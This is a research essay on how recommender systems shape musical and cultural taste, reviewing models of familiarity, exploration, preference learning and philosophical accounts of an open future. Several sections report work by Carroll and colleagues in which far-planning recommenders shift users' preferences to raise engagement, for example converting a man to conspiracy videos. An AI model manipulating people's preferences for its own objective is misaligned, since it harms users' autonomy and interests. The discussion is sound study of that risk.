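The first system would stay with A forever if it planned only three plays ahead, even if it knew every number in the example. Once A had worn out, three more plays of it would give 12, while the first three plays of B would give 10. If the system planned four plays ahead, it would compare 16 for A with 19 for B and switch.

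Knight thinks real platforms are in much the same position, because their tests run for weeks or months while people's tastes in genres develop over years or decades. Netflix's four-week test of GenRec is an example, although some companies, including Spotify, have tried to optimise for longer periods.

### How a mistaken platform can predict well

The platform that doesn't model familiarity assigns each genre a fixed quality, which it estimates from people's responses. Suppose it has played A many times and B once. It estimates A's quality at 4 and B's at 1. It predicts a response of 4 to the next play of A, and the listener's response is 4. Every prediction it checks is right, although the fourth play of B would have given 9.

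Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The platform's beliefs guide its choices, and those choices produce only data that agree with the beliefs. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) covers the wider class of problems in which someone chooses as well as they can and keeps learning from the results, but within an incorrect model of their surroundings.

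This trap is harder to escape than an ordinary feedback loop because showing the work once appears to justify the low estimate. Even regular checks may not help, because if the listener's familiarity with B fades between attempts, each attempt will give about 1 again and the platform will collect more and more evidence that B is poor.

According to Knight's proofs, the rate at which this platform tries unfamiliar work eventually falls to zero. Dolan also describes a pattern that Knight calls straddling, in which the platform alternates between two bad choices. It plays a very good item so often that the listener is sick of it, and a mediocre one just often enough to confirm that it is mediocre. A longer rest would restore the good item, but the platform treats quality as fixed, so it has no reason to try one. Large catalogues make the problem worse, in Knight's view, because the platform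 can rotate efficiently among familiar works while excellent unfamiliar ones stay undiscovered.

Knight sees a similar pattern in superhero films. Their success gave studios a reason to make more until audiences tired of them, and 2025 was the first year since 2011 in which no superhero film grossed more than $700 million worldwide. This is suggestive, but revenue can also fall because the films are worse or fewer people go to the cinema.

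### Why some mistakes help

Knight checked the proofs with computer simulations, averaging over 1,000 trials. Listeners did best when the platform's predictions contained a moderate amount of random error. The errors led the platform to occasionally play something unfamiliar instead of always staying with what already worked, which exposed listeners to new styles and gave them a break from old ones. The benefit was clearer when the simulation included three or more items, because more competitors could then keep a promising new item off the list.

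In the example with genres A and B, suppose the first system plays A five times and then chooses B twice by mistake. The mistakes lose 4 points, since B gives 1 and 3 where A would have given 4 and 4. But the next play of B is now worth 6, so the system switches to B without further mistakes, and the total after ten plays is 56 instead of 49.

Large errors do harm because the platform's recommendations no longer reflect what the listener might enjoy. If the example had eight more genres, each always worth 1 point per play to this listener, a system with estimates so poor that it played each of the ten genres once would total 14 points. In Knight's simulations, too, welfare rose with error up to a point and then fell. Welfare starts to fall when a little more error loses more through unsuitable plays than it gains through new tastes and rest for old ones. That point depends on factors such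 as how many works in the catalogue the listener could come to love, so the best error level in a simulation could not be used to set the level for an actual service.

Random error is also an inefficient way to introduce anyone to a style. If the system in the example chose B by mistake only once, the next play of B would be worth 3, but the system would go back to A, and the listener would have lost 3 points with no later benefit. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, points out that a platform could introduce variety deliberately instead of relying on mistakes. A human editor can do this by staying with a difficult record after a weak first response. Knight recommends that platforms commit to more exploration than seems worthwhile in any single test, judge the results over longer periods, and track how familiar their past recommendations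 have made each style. Tracking familiarity is probably the most useful of these, because it would let a service distinguish a listener who dislikes a style from one who has hardly heard it.

### Tastes that people have but do not know

Knight's listeners acquire new tastes. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, assume instead that people have fixed preferences, which they have to discover by trying things. This is hard because people often experience several things at once. Someone who has seen only three-hour subtitled films can't tell whether the subtitles or the length put them off, but watching a short subtitled film would help them find out.

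In this model, enjoyment of a bundle is a known baseline plus the values of its parts, with some random noise. People estimate those values from everything they have consumed so far, using the standard statistical method of least squares. After each experience they revise their estimates:

new estimates = old estimates + weights × (actual enjoyment − expected enjoyment)

The weights depend on which things the person has previously had together. Della Lena and colleagues work through a case with four goods, which could be singers. A listener has heard each of them once alone, and has also heard singer 1 with singer 2, singer 2 with singer 3, and singer 3 with singer 4. Now the listener hears singer 1 alone again and enjoys it one point more than expected. The estimate for singer 1 rises by 13/34, or about 0.38. The listener now credits singer 1 with more of the enjoyment of their duet with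 singer 2, so the estimate for singer 2 falls by 0.15. By the same reasoning, singer 3 gains 0.06 and singer 4 loses 0.03.

People learn nothing from some combinations of items. Suppose a viewer expects 1.2 points from a comedy and 0.9 from a documentary, but each would give 1. The viewer then expects 3 points from an evening of two documentaries and one comedy, and gets 3. Both estimates are wrong, but the viewer has no reason to change either.

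People learn their preferences fastest when they try things one at a time and equally often. If a provider offers bundles without knowing anyone's preferences, repeating the combinations a person has had most often slows learning the most. Della Lena and colleagues compare this to recommenders' tendency to favour popular works. To speed learning up, the provider has to break the usual combinations, for instance by giving extra weight to works with few links to the rest of the person's history. This probably matters more for films, where viewers judge the story, the actors and the style together, than for songs on a playlist, which listeners can play or skip one by one.

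A sampler with one piece from each of many genres is an excellent way to learn a listener's preferences if they are fixed. But if appreciation has to build up, the same sampler gives genre B a score of 1 and puts the listener off. Most people's tastes presumably involve some of both, and a service can't tell from a single skip whether the listener dislikes a genre or just hasn't heard enough of it.

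They also differ about whether platforms have an interest in doing better. Knight argues that more exploration could benefit both the platform and its users, which would make the present situation largely a mistake. Della Lena and colleagues consider a monopolist who knows what a consumer would really enjoy and cares enough about future profit. This firm helps the consumer discover an undervalued product only if that product, once the consumer knows its worth, would earn a higher profit margin than the consumer's current, overrated favourite. For example, if the favourite earns a margin of 5 and the undervalued product would earn 4, the firm makes more by keeping the consumer mistaken. A streaming service with a flat monthly fee does not set a price for each title, so its incentives are less direct, but it may still prefer works that it owns or can license cheaply.

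### Why some national markets lose variety

Both models follow one person and one provider. In *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, Di Matteo and Sacco (2026) ask why some countries' music markets stay varied while others produce mostly formulaic songs. They also treat taste as learned, with each encounter shifting a listener's taste according to a balance between the comfort of the familiar and the reward of the new. They base this on active inference, a theory from cognitive science in which people act partly to make the world match their expectations and partly to learn about it.

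In one simulation of many interacting listeners, the variety of what people listen to drops sharply once algorithmic curation passes a threshold. If this is right, a country could keep adding personalised recommendation with little visible effect and then lose variety quickly. Listeners with more cultural capital (Bourdieu's term for the knowledge and habits that come largely from upbringing and education) are more resistant to the narrowing. The music on offer also becomes more alike when strong curation is combined with strong pressure to conform, and a country's institutions affect how concentrated the audience is on a few winners.

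The result about cultural capital changes the argument over elitism because, if narrowing mainly affects people who did not grow up with a wide range of music, leaving everything to the recommender has a class bias, as an editor's choices may.

Di Matteo and Sacco compare the model with music in Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and with Italy's Sanremo Festival, a televised song contest. These four cases can show whether the model plausibly describes real markets, but they cannot isolate the effect of recommenders, because the countries also differ in language, size, broadcasting and the power of their record companies. Sanremo began in 1951, so Italian pop had a powerful gatekeeper long before recommenders existed.

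They also conclude that if people's preferences adapt to a poor selection, their contentment with it is weak evidence that the market serves them well, and economists can't judge cultural markets by revealed preference alone. This is a fair warning, but it applies to every market. Listeners in a varied market have adapted to their surroundings too, and a critic could use the argument to dismiss any choice they disliked. Mill's test partly solves this problem, because people who know both kinds of music well can at least compare them.

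### How much depends on the curve

Knight's conclusion about new styles holds even without the falling half of the curve. Suppose A levelled off at 7 and B at 9, with no staleness. Ten plays of A would total 67 and ten plays of B would total 73, but A would still score higher in a test of fewer than seven plays. The platform would still give up on B too early, though resting a favourite would have no value.

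The example works only if enjoyment rises over the early plays before it falls. If enjoyment only fell with each play and never recovered, always picking the better next play would be the best possible policy, because each genre's best plays would come first. The new style, B, must also become enjoyable enough to make up for the points lost while the listener learns to like it. If B peaked at 5 and then wore down to 4, as A does, the listener would never recover those points.

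*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) includes a set of simulations without staleness, in which people simply come to like whatever they see more of. The more heavily the recommender favoured its top-scoring items, the more engagement it got, and the gain was larger when exposure had a stronger effect on liking. The boredom of Knight's listeners therefore depends on the falling half of the curve. The simulations also raise the question of whether engagement is a valid measure when recommendations change what people like.

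The evidence for the curve comes mainly from psychology. Knight cites Robert Zajonc, who showed in 1968 that people tend to like words, symbols and faces more after seeing them repeatedly, and Daniel Berlyne, who related pleasure to novelty and complexity in 1970. Their laboratory experiments used simple material, whereas Knight's curve describes a person's relation to a whole style over years.

Some newer research used real platforms but tested other things. In a field experiment on the Chinese app WeChat, *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) found that users in every group preferred to click on articles that were less diverse and repeated what they had already seen. This fits the idea that familiarity increases liking, but people may have clicked on familiar subjects because they were already interested in them. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) sets out a theory in which curiosity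 is greatest when a recommendation differs moderately from what a viewer is used to. In this theory, the ideal difference grows if the viewer has recently watched less familiar things, which would support introducing people to new work in steps. A survey and an online experiment at an Asian video-streaming platform checked the measure of curiosity, but curiosity about a film does not show that a viewer will come to enjoy its genre more over time.

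It is also unclear whether people tire of individual songs or whole styles. Knight told Dolan that the idea came partly from Spotify, which kept repeating songs it had found until Knight could no longer bear them. Most people have felt this way about a song, but many jazz fans have listened to jazz all their lives. If people tire of songs much faster than of styles, a platform could prevent most of the boredom by playing different songs in the same style. It would still need to give listeners time to warm to new styles, because on the rising half of the curve, liking grows with exposure.

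None of the three models measures what happens to users of a real platform. Knight recruited no participants, and as Salvador notes, the model does not analyse the behaviour of Netflix or Spotify subscribers. The model also does not test Knight's separate remark that Spotify's recommendations have become more conservative.

Knight proposes comparing algorithmic playlists with human-curated ones by how quickly listeners tire of each. But curators differ from algorithms in many ways, so a difference in boredom alone would not confirm the curve. Researchers could test the curve more directly by randomly assigning people to hear two, ten or thirty different songs in a style new to them, and later asking how much they enjoy unfamiliar songs in that style. They might have to follow people for years to observe a complete cycle of taste, but the rise, which matters most for the growth of taste, could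 show up within months.

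## Whether a recommender can leave a person's future tastes open

Knight's remedy for stuck taste is a platform that plans further ahead and keeps recommending a new style until listeners warm to it. Such a platform could also steer people towards whatever tastes suit the company. To distinguish helping someone's taste develop from steering it for the company's benefit, we need some idea of what the company owes to the person a user may become.

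### From a child's future to an adult's taste

In 1980, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have "rights-in-trust", which he summed up as a right to an open future. A child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate the child's right to make that choice as an adult by closing off the options early. One of his examples was a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Someone who leaves school at fourteen to learn farming will find it hard to become an engineer at thirty.

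Much of this does not carry over to adults. Parents hold a child's rights in trust because the child cannot use them yet, whereas adults can use theirs, including to close options. Someone who decides at forty to listen only to heavy metal wrongs nobody, and losing the chance to love Monteverdi matters much less than losing an education. The complaint against a third party who closes options without the person's knowledge does carry over. An adult's later self, like Feinberg's child, has to live with decisions it had no part in. This is an ordinary part of life when the person made those decisions earlier, but the later self has a grievance if a company made them to keep engagement high. The grievance is fairly mild, because people can cancel a subscription.

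A person's future tastes are open if that person can still come to like things that their past behaviour does not predict. This requires a range of works within reach, the ability to reverse course, and the capacity to judge one's own tastes. A service can provide some of these without the others. A catalogue with four hundred operas provides range, at least for people who search it. But a viewer who watched forty crime documentaries during an illness may see little else on the home screen for months afterwards, and so have range without an easy way back. A listener who has both range and a way back may still be a poor judge. For example, someone who has heard only loud, heavily compressed recordings could mistake the quiet opening of an orchestral piece for a technical fault.

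Openness also can't mean keeping as many options as possible. Critics of Feinberg have pointed out that no upbringing does that, because time spent practising the violin can't be spent on something else. Someone who spends ten years listening seriously to Indian classical music has less time for jazz, but few people would call that a loss of freedom.

### What a recommender can tell people about themselves

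In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2025) approaches the capacity to judge through authenticity. Brown describes two dimensions of authenticity and allows that there may be others. One comes from Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the desires people simply have and those they want to have. A lawyer who chose law to please her parents but wishes she were a painter acts every day on a desire she does not endorse. The other is self-understanding, because people need to know what they endorse before they can act on it.

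In Brown's view, recommenders work against the first dimension because they learn from behaviour, which is poor evidence of what people endorse. Someone who stays on a video for twelve seconds may enjoy such videos, or may find them a waste of time but hard to ignore. Brown also cites a field experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who gave people a way to set firm limits on their phone use. Although they weren't paid to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them to the end, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. This is good evidence that people use their phones more than they want to, but weaker evidence about what they want from them, since someone can be unhappy about the hours spent on a phone and still be happy with the songs.

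*Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) uses Netflix as an example and suggests that such systems may not allow people to form desires about their desires at all. However, the people who limited their own phone use evidently still formed such desires.

Recommenders can also help with self-understanding. Brown describes how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, noticed that Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and that Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist, and came to realise that she was bisexual. Another philosopher, Casey Doyle, objects that people who let an algorithm tell them what they think or feel give up the job of making up their own minds. Brown replies that the recommendations raised a question, which House answered herself rather than deferring to them.

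The same could happen with taste. A listener who thinks of herself as a rock fan might notice that half of her suggestions are Malian guitar records, and only then realise what she has been enjoying. But she might be wrong about why she was shown them. In one of Brown's invented cases, a progressive Muslim woman sees a lot of conservative religious content and concludes that she behaves like a conservative, when the recommendations are based on her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants services to explain what they mean by "users like you" and to give people more control over what they see.

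Brown admits that these two aims can conflict. If House had chosen everything by request, she would probably never have asked for the playlist that started her thinking. Brown suggests that a service could report the pattern it has found and ask whether the user wants more of the same. This seems a good idea, but it works only for tastes that already show in a person's behaviour, and some people are trying to acquire a taste that does not show yet.

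### The listener who wants to love opera

The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration, in a 2018 book of that name. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson, 2024) gives a detailed and hostile account of it. An aspirant works to acquire a value that they grasp only in part, and pursues it for its own sake without yet being able to say what is good about it. Someone who goes to medical school for a secure career or joins a gym for their health is not an aspirant, because they already understand their aim. One of Callard's main examples is a student in a music appreciation class, who acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons. These stand in for the better reasons the student will have once she has learned to hear the music.

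A woman who wants to love opera might try *Tosca*, *Carmen* and *The Marriage of Figaro* in one week and give up on each after two minutes. If her profile in the first section's model is (0.9, 0.1), work B at (0, 1) represents opera, and a skip counts as 0, then the predicted score for opera is 0.1 and the error is −0.1. With a step of 0.1, her second coordinate falls from 0.1 to 0.09 after one skip and to about 0.035 after ten. The more operas she tries and skips, the less opera the service will offer her, because it doesn't take into account that she is trying to learn to love it. Her skips are very poor evidence of that aim, although they are good evidence of what she enjoyed on those evenings.

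Engineers might help her by reading the same log more carefully. People who dislike opera don't usually start a new one every few days, and if she lasts two minutes in March and fifteen in May, her response to it is changing. Engineers could treat repeated returns after a skip as a sign of interest. She could also tell the service what she wants, using the kind of tool researchers have begun to test, but she can't tell it which opera would win her over because she doesn't yet know what she will like about opera.

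How much a recommender could do here depends partly on whether Wolfson's main objection to Callard is right. In Wolfson's reading, Callard's music student respects music but takes no pleasure in it, which leaves unexplained why she ever starts. Wolfson prefers Plato's picture of the lover, who is somewhere between ignorance and wisdom and already wants what they only half know. If Wolfson is right, our listener probably already enjoys some of the music, perhaps one duet from a film that she has played thirty times. A recommender can find that duet in her history and work outwards from it. Presumably some people are like this listener and others are like Callard's student, who enjoys none of the music so far. Her history gives a recommender nothing to start from, so she needs a teacher.

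Someone may want to love opera mainly because their colleagues do, much as Brown's lawyer went into law for her parents. Callard's requirement that the aspirant pursue the thing for its own sake excludes such cases in theory, but a streaming service can't tell the two motives apart, and most people would not want it to try.

### Predicting a shift and penalising it

The opera listener wants her preferences to change, but computer scientists have mostly worried about changes that users didn't ask for. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (Micah Carroll and co-authors, 2021) proposes that designers predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it, decide which changes are safe, and train the system to avoid the rest. The full version is *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan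 and colleagues, 2022).

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the team trains a model on past lists of recommendations and the choices people made from them. At each step the model estimates the user's current preferences, and the team checks whether that estimate predicts the next choice. To test a new recommender, the team has it generate a list, uses the model to simulate the user's choice from that list, and adds the choice to the user's history. Repeating this process produces a forecast of how each user's preferences would change.

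Deciding what is safe is harder. The team offers two rough standards. The first is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The second is "natural" change, which ideally means how preferences would develop if users knew the whole catalogue and had full control over the process. Since no such users exist, the team instead uses the preferences that users would develop if the recommendations were random.

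Write u(t) for the user's preferences at time t, u(0) for the initial preferences, n(t) for the natural ones, and x(t) for the item the user chooses. The dot stands for the product of coordinates that gave the scores in the first section. An ordinary system that plans ahead maximises the total of u(t)·x(t) over time. The penalised system maximises the total of

u(t)·x(t) + v × u(0)·x(t) + w × n(t)·x(t)

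where v and w are weights that the designer sets. In words, what users choose should please them as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become without the recommender. The system loses points if only the people it has changed would enjoy its recommendations.

All the tests used simulated users. The team made them behave more predictably in some regions of taste than in others, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving them to the predictable regions. They compared systems that planned ahead with short-sighted ones that aimed only at the next response, and gave the three terms equal weight. The scores below are averages over 1,000 users, and the totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

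| System | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the system that planned ahead got the most engagement by shifting people's tastes towards content their earlier selves would not have liked at all. With the penalty, it left their tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been. Carroll and his co-authors describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is almost 30 per cent, and few companies would accept that voluntarily.

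Those figures also assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. When Carroll and colleagues trained an unpenalised system on the learned model, the model estimated its total at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised system higher, which is what a designer most needs to know. However, a company relying on its own forecast would have badly underestimated the harm. The researchers deliberately built a setting that rewards manipulation, so their results show that the method can detect the problem without establishing how common it is in real services.

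### Why short-sighted systems are no safer

Stopping a system from planning ahead may remove its reason to change people, but the table shows that this isn't enough to prevent the change. The short-sighted system without a penalty pushed users in the same direction as the one that planned ahead, though less far. It kept offering what did best at that moment, and people's preferences shifted in response.

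*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains how a recommender's choices depend on how far ahead it plans. A system that looks one step ahead does best by showing clickbait, because people click on it. Only a system that plans further ahead accounts for the trust that clickbait destroys, which is one reason YouTube experimented with longer planning. In the opposite example, longer planning leads a system to convert a man who does not want to see conspiracy videos. The first video loses the system 100 points, but it makes him value each later one at 100, so converting him yields a net gain from the third step onwards. The paper also proves, for simple cases with a single, permanent change of preferences, that a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about if the person yields more engagement on average afterwards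 than they ever could before.

That result holds whether or not the change is a good one. In the example from the previous section, a system that planned three plays ahead kept a listener on worn-out genre A, while one that planned four ahead taught them to enjoy genre B. The calculation that leads a system to teach someone to enjoy jazz would also lead it to gradually move them to whatever music keeps them listening longest. Knight's advice to plan further ahead therefore also needs a way to tell good changes in taste from bad ones.

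### How hard it is to leave a genre

Another approach measures how easily people can change their tastes, regardless of direction. In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) call their measure the barrier to exit. It is meant to capture how much effort a person needs before a system recognises that their preferences have changed. They tried it on data from MovieLens, a film-rating site run by the University of Minnesota.

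The measure weights each of a person's ratings by how well the work fits a category, so a five-star thriller adds 5 to a reader's thriller score, and a four-star horror novel that is half a thriller adds 2. The reader's normal range is the average of their recent scores plus or minus two standard deviations. If the score rises above that range and later drops below it, this counts as a change of preference. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between, so a reader whose scores on the way down were 7, 5 and 4 has a barrier of 16.

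Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied this to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by about 1.8 per cent a year, or 43 per cent over the period, after allowing for differences between readers, between categories and in how much people rated. This is one of the few attempts to test the worry on a commercial service, and the trend is in the direction critics of Amazon would expect.

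The cause of the rising barrier is much less clear. The data contain ratings but no recommendations, and Amazon's system probably learns more from what people browse and buy than from ratings. Readers who lost interest in thrillers more gradually, for reasons of their own, would also produce one. The early years have few ratings, so a small number of readers has a large influence on the trend. Rystrøm acknowledges most of this and says the study offers no "smoking gun".

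The sample is the most serious problem. The full dataset has about 15 million users, but the barrier to exit is defined only for people who rated many books and whose scores in some category went from unusually high to unusually low. That left 50,626 people, or about one in 300. Rystrøm warns that they are far more active than ordinary customers. They also all managed to leave a category, so the measure excludes the readers we should worry about, those who wanted to move on from a category such as thrillers and never did.

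The measure also captures little about growth, because it tracks only whether people leave their existing tastes. It would miss a thriller reader who takes up poetry and keeps reading thrillers.

Rystrøm suggests that researchers could test the system itself with invented users. They could set up accounts that watch crime documentaries for a month, switch them all to opera on the same day, and count how many days pass before the home screen reflects the change. This would measure the service's own contribution, and they could repeat the test every year and on several services.

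### When the penalty also prevents growth

When a person's taste grows, their preferences change, so if a designer penalises a recommender for all preference shifts, the system will discourage self-cultivation (Bildung) as well as manipulation.

The opera listener shows how strong this effect can be. Let A be the pop music she already plays. She starts at (0.9, 0.1), and random recommendations would have taken her to (0.9, 0.2). Suppose that a year of patient help would take her to (0.5, 1.8), so that she ends up enjoying opera twice as much as she ever enjoyed pop. With equal weights, the penalised system would score one evening at the end of that year like this:

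- opera, if the system has helped her: 1.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 2.1
- pop, if it has left her as she was: 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7

The system would leave her with pop. It would guide her towards opera only if she would end up enjoying it more than two and a half times as much as pop, and counting the dull evenings along the way would raise that threshold.

Random recommendations are a poor standard of natural change. If one track in two hundred is opera, someone who hears twenty random tracks a day will hear opera about once every ten days, which is hardly enough to learn from. People who come to love opera have nearly always heard it more often than that, through a parent, a friend or a season of broadcasts, and this standard would class all of those influences as unnatural.

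Carroll and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody should want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed, and that their list of safe shifts will leave out some good ones. A designer could add to the list, for example by including the paths that listeners took when they learned to love opera through radio or evening classes. That would help our listener, but someone would have to choose the paths, and there would be none to add for a genre with no such history, like hip-hop in 1978.

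They also note that by "preference" they mean only whatever explains a person's choices at the moment. The opera listener's wish to change is therefore not part of u(t), and her preferences in the model are those of someone who skips opera.

A better formula would not solve this problem. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematics can describe harmful influence or welcome influence. The numbers that describe the man and the conspiracy videos (dislike at first, then strong attraction) could also describe a woman and *Tosca*. So a system that has data only on how preferences changed, and how much people enjoyed things along the way, can't distinguish manipulation from an education. It needs further information, and the obvious source is the person concerned.

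### Asking the person concerned

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and ask how to govern it. Their framework is theoretical and covers AI systems in general. One of its conditions is reflective endorsement, which means that a person looking back at the end of the process should not wish it had gone differently, or at least not by more than a set amount.

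Judging a recommender by the user's later approval fits the growth of taste very well, since only someone who has come to love opera knows what there is to love. But the recommender has helped to shape the tastes the user judges it by, so a service that aims at later approval can get it by changing what people approve of. In an example from the 2024 paper, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that she is happier if it soothes her worries about health, and she ends up contentedly eating fast food. She approves afterwards, though she would have been horrified at the start.

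Kanwal and Tran add other conditions to prevent this, and one of them could hinder our listener. It limits how much conflict a system may cause between a person's layers of preference, such as momentary wants and long-term commitments. An aspirant like her has this kind of conflict whenever she sits through an act that bores her. Kanwal and Tran allow some conflict and want systems to help people keep their commitments, but a system could also end the conflict by letting her forget about opera.

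Asking people beforehand avoids relying on a judgment that the recommender may have changed. If the listener says in January that she wants to love opera, recommendations made later in the year can't have given her that wish. But people can be wrong about what they will be glad of. The 2024 paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hates it once he becomes one. An assistant that served only his original wish would keep him writing. Requiring prior consent also rules out any taste that a person doesn't expect to acquire. For example, few of the first admirers of *Fanny* would have asked to become readers who couldn't stand it.

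Reversibility, the requirement that people be able to go back, seems more modest. It makes more sense to require it of the service than of the person, because much learning is permanent. A listener who has learned to hear when a singer is flat can't decide to stop hearing it, and Jauss's readers could not go back to enjoying Feydeau. The service should let people restore their old recommendations, or stop getting any, within days.

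Four invented cases show how these tests classify different changes. The last column indicates whether the person could go back to enjoying what they liked before.

| Change | Approved beforehand | Approved afterwards | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman asks for help with opera and comes to love it | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| A disco fan happens on early hip-hop and comes to love it | No | Yes | Mostly |
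| A viewer drifts into watching only what is cheapest to supply, and is content | No | Yes | Mostly |
| A man achieves his ambition to appreciate only difficult music, and misses the songs he used to love | Yes | No | No |

The answers are the same throughout for the disco fan and the drifting viewer, yet most people would welcome the first change and be uneasy about the second. Requiring approval both before and after the change would rule out both. A stricter version, considered in the 2024 paper, requires every self a person might become to prefer the system to no system at all. Often the only system that passes is one that does nothing. This version would also rule out the opera listener's case, because the self that skips *Tosca* gets little from all those evenings, and the formalism cannot directly express her preference for becoming someone else.

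*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) suggests judging a change by how it came about. The paper deals with beliefs. It contrasts rhetoric, which tries to persuade an audience for some purpose, with Socratic philosophy, which it treats as a way to change people's views while leaving those views their own. In matters of taste, the nearest equivalent to Socratic philosophy is a critic or teacher who says what to listen for, so that listeners can check for themselves. This test would count against the viewer's drift, which nobody explained or argued for. But it would count equally against the disco fan, who kept hearing the records at parties, and against most people's love of the music their parents played.

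The two may differ in what they can compare. The disco fan still hears disco every weekend and knows what hip-hop adds. The viewer has seen nothing else for two years, so their contentment is weak evidence. A service could find out more by giving such viewers a month of quite different programmes, including some they used to love, and then letting them choose. If they went back to the cheap shows, their approval would be much stronger evidence than before. This is close to Mill's test, but it also requires the experience of the alternative to be recent. The result would not be conclusive, because people also go back to things they wish they could give up, so the service would have to ask viewers about their choice as well as observe it.

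Feinberg faced a similar puzzle about children, since the adult whose choices parents are supposed to protect is partly the product of those parents. He answered that even small children have leanings of their own, which parents should give more weight as the child grows. A recommender that followed this approach would ask the opera listener every month or so whether she wants to go on, and each time she would know a little more about opera. She could stop at any point, and no single version of her would decide for all the others. Small steps can still lead people to tastes they would have rejected at the outset, and a company that chose both the steps and the wording of the questions could exploit this. It would be safer if someone outside the company could check what tastes people ended up with.

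## Diversity and discovery at Spotify and Netflix

Outsiders can rarely check what tastes people end up with, because the streaming companies hold the logs and decide which experiments to run. Most of the public evidence comes from papers by the companies' own researchers. Spotify and Netflix have published more than most, and some of their results are unfavorable to recommenders.

### Broad and narrow listeners

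Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, analysed 28 days of listening in July 2019 by more than 100 million paying subscribers. They placed songs in an embedding space built from 850 million playlists, where songs that often share a playlist are close together. They scored each listener by the average cosine similarity between the songs played and the average position of everything that listener had played. Cosine similarity is 1 for two positions in the same direction and 0 for two at a right angle, so lower scores mean broader listening. In the example with works A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1), someone who plays A nine times and B once scores 0.91, and someone who plays them equally often scores 0.71.

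The team compared what people chose for themselves, by searching or playing their own collections, with what Spotify chose for them. Nearly everyone's listening was more varied when they chose for themselves. Listeners whose taste broadened between July 2018 and July 2019 tended to shift towards their own playlists and away from Spotify's.

This doesn't establish that recommendations narrow anyone's taste. People may turn on a radio station built around one song when they want more of the same, and search when they want something different. Anderson and colleagues also counted charts and human editors' playlists as Spotify's choices, and these usually keep to a theme too. Part of the contrast may arise because a themed playlist is less varied than a whole record collection.

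Broad listeners were also much better customers. The table shows how many percentage points each group was above or below the overall average a year after the team measured its listening.

| Group | Narrow listeners | Broad listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Least active subscribers who had left | +30 | +5 |
| Very active subscribers who had left | +3 | −7 |
| Most active free users who had started paying | +3 | +38 |

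Each row compares people who played similar numbers of songs, so heavy use doesn't explain the gap. But as Anderson and colleagues say, the link may not be causal, since someone who loves music may both listen widely and keep paying. The scores are fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between one July and the next, which suggests they reflect a lasting trait more than something a service could easily change.

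Their one randomised test covered 540,000 users of Spotify's free version for a week. Spotify gave them playlists of songs from particular decades and ranked the songs in different ways. Ranking songs by closeness to the listener's taste, instead of by popularity, increased plays by 26 per cent among listeners with narrow taste and by 10 per cent among those with broad taste. The test doesn't show whether personalisation makes taste narrower, or whether broader listening keeps people subscribing.

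### Ten podcasts to try

Spotify's podcast experiment in April and May 2019 comes closer to causal evidence on diversity. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports on 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. All of them saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. For one group, a model used each person's music history and demographic details to pick the ten. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among users of their own age group, gender and country. The shelf disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast.

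Spotify assigned the groups at random, so the 28.9 per cent increase in podcast streams can be attributed to the personal shelf. But the average rose only from about 0.08 streams per person to 0.10, so most people in both groups streamed no podcasts.

To measure individual diversity, Holtz and colleagues used Spotify's thirteen podcast categories and a formula called Shannon entropy:

diversity = the sum, over all categories, of −s × ln(s)

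where s is a category's share of the person's listening. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who splits their listening evenly between comedy and true crime scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average score was 11.5 per cent lower with the personal shelf. At the same time, listeners differed more from one another, by a measure that rose about 6 per cent. Individual diversity fell while aggregate diversity rose, the reverse of what Barlacchi and colleagues found with simulated shoppers.

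Holtz and colleagues point out that the 11.5 per cent is not a causal estimate, because the personal shelf drew in people who would otherwise have played nothing and who may differ from other listeners. The figure for aggregate diversity deserves similar caution, since it also covers only people who played something. The team therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either shelf. Nobody can identify these people individually, so the estimate relies on a statistical model of who they are. For them, the personal shelf lowered the score by 0.07, about a tenth of the difference in score between playing one category and splitting plays evenly between two. They also played slightly fewer podcasts, which may account for some of the drop.

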